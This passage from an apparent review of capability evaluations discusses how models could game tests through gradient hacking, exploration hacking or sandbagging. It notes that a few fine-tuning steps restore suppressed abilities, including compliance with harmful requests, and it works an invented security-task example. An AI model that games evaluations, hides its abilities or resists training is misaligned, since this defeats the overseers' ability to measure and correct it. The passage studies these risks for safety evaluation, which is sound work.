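Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) matches each kind of test with one key assumption. Prompting is reliable if the model is not gaming the evaluation. Reinforcement learning is reliable if the model is not "exploration hacking", or avoiding the successful actions that training would reward. Supervised fine-tuning, with training and test examples from the same distribution, is reliable if the model is not "gradient hacking", or behaving in ways that steer the weight updates, for example by committing to fail badly whenever training changes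 its goals.

To defeat a fine-tuning test, a model would have to predict how changes to its own weights would affect its behaviour. Hubinger thinks this is so hard that we can probably trust these tests until models are well beyond human ability. The exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

Redwood Research also thinks gradient hacking would require advanced abilities, but worries more about ordinary failures. They disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. Hubinger's example is a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split at random. The answers are known and short, so weak demonstrators and long answers are not a problem. Redwood Research is thinking of tasks such as evading a monitor, where there may be few examples and nobody may know the best strategy.

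They also disagree about whether the absence of gradient hacking is enough. Redwood Research has the better argument, since a run with too few examples or a bad learning rate can fail without any interference from the model. Hubinger's test measures what a model can do after training, including anything the training taught it, so it is suitable for judging what a customer with fine-tuning access could do. It may overstate what a user who can only prompt the model could do.

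Later evidence supports Hubinger's view that gradient hacking is difficult. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws on attempts to make models resist fine-tuning. One such method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for resistance, yet several hundred steps of further training consistently undo it. A model trying to resist its own training would have less control over it than TAR's developers had. *TamperBench* (2026) likewise found that none of 21 open-weight models withstood tampering. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning of roughly human-level models, and developers' failure to find resistant weights does not prove that none exist.

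Judgements about access depend heavily on whether correct demonstrations are available. Carlsmith (2023) proposes in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* that if a model can do a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can almost always get the model to do it. In the post's example, the owner of a computer doesn't know how to hack it, and only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on it. The owner can check for the banana but has no demonstration to train on, which leaves reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues' resistant models show that reinforcement learning can fail even when the model has the ability. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis for abilities that nobody else can demonstrate.

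### The measures compared

The table lists what each measure requires and what it can support. "From above" means the true distance is at most the measured one.

| Measure | Unit | Access needed | What it bounds | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | Percentage points | Text access, or more for some methods | The best achievable score, from below | A default score that is low because of format or test software |
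| Soft-prompt tokens | Trained vectors | Weights, or gradients through them | Distance through the input, from above | Vectors that carry the answer themselves, or unstable training |
| Trained parameters | Number of parameters | Weights | Parameters needed, from above | Learning the answer format |
| Demonstrations | Solved examples | Fine-tuning | Examples needed, from above | Examples that teach the task or are worse than the model's best |
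| Program bits | Bits | Weights | Shortest program that uses the model, from above | Length of the code, and no count of the cost of finding or running the program |
| EDL | Bits | Fine-tuning and a record of losses | Neither capability nor distance; it estimates what one training procedure absorbed | Training procedure and answer format |
| Default probability | Probability per sample, or bits | Text access | The behaviour's frequency on similar prompts, within statistical error | Prompts in use that differ from those in the test |

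Only the default probability gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, and that limit no longer holds once someone uses a different kind of prompt.

The access column matters as much as the units. Nordby notes that soft prompts are a realistic attack only if a company lets users supply their own vectors, and recommends them mainly for developers and authorised testers. A distance of one soft token is alarming if the weights are public, but it is much weaker evidence of what users can do if they can only type.

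### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The most consistent finding is that a little training often recovers an ability that a model already has. This held for the locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues, and for the ordinary models in *Bits That Count* and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Che and colleagues could also restore suppressed knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues warn that if the same holds for dangerous abilities, people with few resources may be able to bring them out.

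In the studies of hidden or suppressed abilities, however, the researchers knew that the ability was present before training, so their results show how often training recovers an ability that is present. An evaluator also needs to know how often training raises the score when the ability was absent. Suppose 16 demonstrations raise the score sharply for 90% of abilities that are present and 20% of those that are absent, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the ability is present. A sharp rise then makes it 82% likely that the ability was present, and no rise makes it 11% likely. If the test is easy to learn from scratch, as tic-tac-toe was in the blind audit, the 20% might be 60%, and a sharp rise would then make it only 60% likely that the ability was present. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier models.

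Measures conflict most clearly when a soft prompt elicits a behaviour easily but written instructions do not, as in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Nordby suggests that an ordinary prompt with a similar effect often exists in principle, but it might be very long, and translating the soft prompt's vectors into their nearest words is not a reliable way to find it. When a soft prompt elicits a behaviour easily, the best response is therefore to search harder for text prompts that do the same.

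A behaviour can also be hard to elicit by prompting but easy to elicit by training. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Fabien Roger gives the example of models that can refuse harmful requests under many different prompts, yet comply after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in their most successful case of suppression. The model scored 26% on the biology questions by default, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised the score to 28%, and the best change to the model raised it to 66%. The 28% describes what people could get from the model if they could only prompt it, so it would be badly misleading if the developer then released the weights, which would let people change the model as well.

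Methods that need similar access can still give different results, as fine-tuning and steering did in *The Elicitation Game*. In that case, the highest reliable score is the one to use for capability, because averaging it with the failures would understate what the model can do.

### One capability, two actors

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 software-security tasks and would consider it dangerous if it solved half of them. The table shows invented results and what they imply for a user with text access and for someone who has the weights.

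| Measure | Result | User with text access | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 8% by default, 30% with the red team's best prompt and scaffold | Can reach at least 30% | Can reach at least 30% |
| Soft-prompt tokens | 4 vectors reach 55% | Cannot enter vectors, but better text may exist | Can reach 55% |
| Trained parameters | 1,000 reach 55% | Cannot train them | Can reach 55% |
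| Demonstrations | 16 reach 60% by fine-tuning, 25% in a prompt | Can reach 25% this way | Can reach 60%, given 16 good solutions |
| Program bits | 20,000 bits reach 55% | Cannot run the program | Needs only a 2.5-kilobyte file |
| EDL | 300 bits, with a final loss close to that after thousands of examples | No direct bearing | Suggests that the ability was mostly there already |
| Default probability | No success in 100 samples on most tasks | At most about 3% per attempt on each, without a better prompt | The same, before any training |

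The answer is clear for someone who holds the weights. With 200 tasks, the standard error on 60% is about 3.5 points, so two standard errors below the result is still 53%. No further safety margin is necessary, because better methods can only raise the best achievable score. It also matters little whether the 16 solutions elicited the ability or taught it, as long as the person can get them. Once somebody publishes the 2.5-kilobyte file, others with the weights won't need the solutions.

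The claim that a text user cannot reach 50% does need a margin. Two standard errors add 6.5 points to the red team's 30%. Suppose also that, with earlier models, the public's best prompts beat the same red team by up to 12 points within six months. The cautious estimate is then

30 + 6.5 + 12 = 48.5%

This is just below the danger line, so the company could reasonably say that the ability is out of reach for six months and then test again. But the estimate assumes one attempt per task. If the model solves 36% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, the same calculation for a user who can check each attempt gives 36 + 6.8 + 12, or 54.8%, and the claim fails. The reliability of the 12 points also depends on the company's record with earlier models, and a new prompting method could produce a larger gain.

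Even if every user gets only one attempt, 48.5% is not an upper limit on what the model might do on an unusual input in use. The fine-tuned score of 60% is the more cautious figure, though some of it may reflect what the demonstrations taught. Because 60% is above the danger line, the company cannot argue that the model lacks the ability. The company would need evidence that the model is not holding back, or safeguards that work even if it is.
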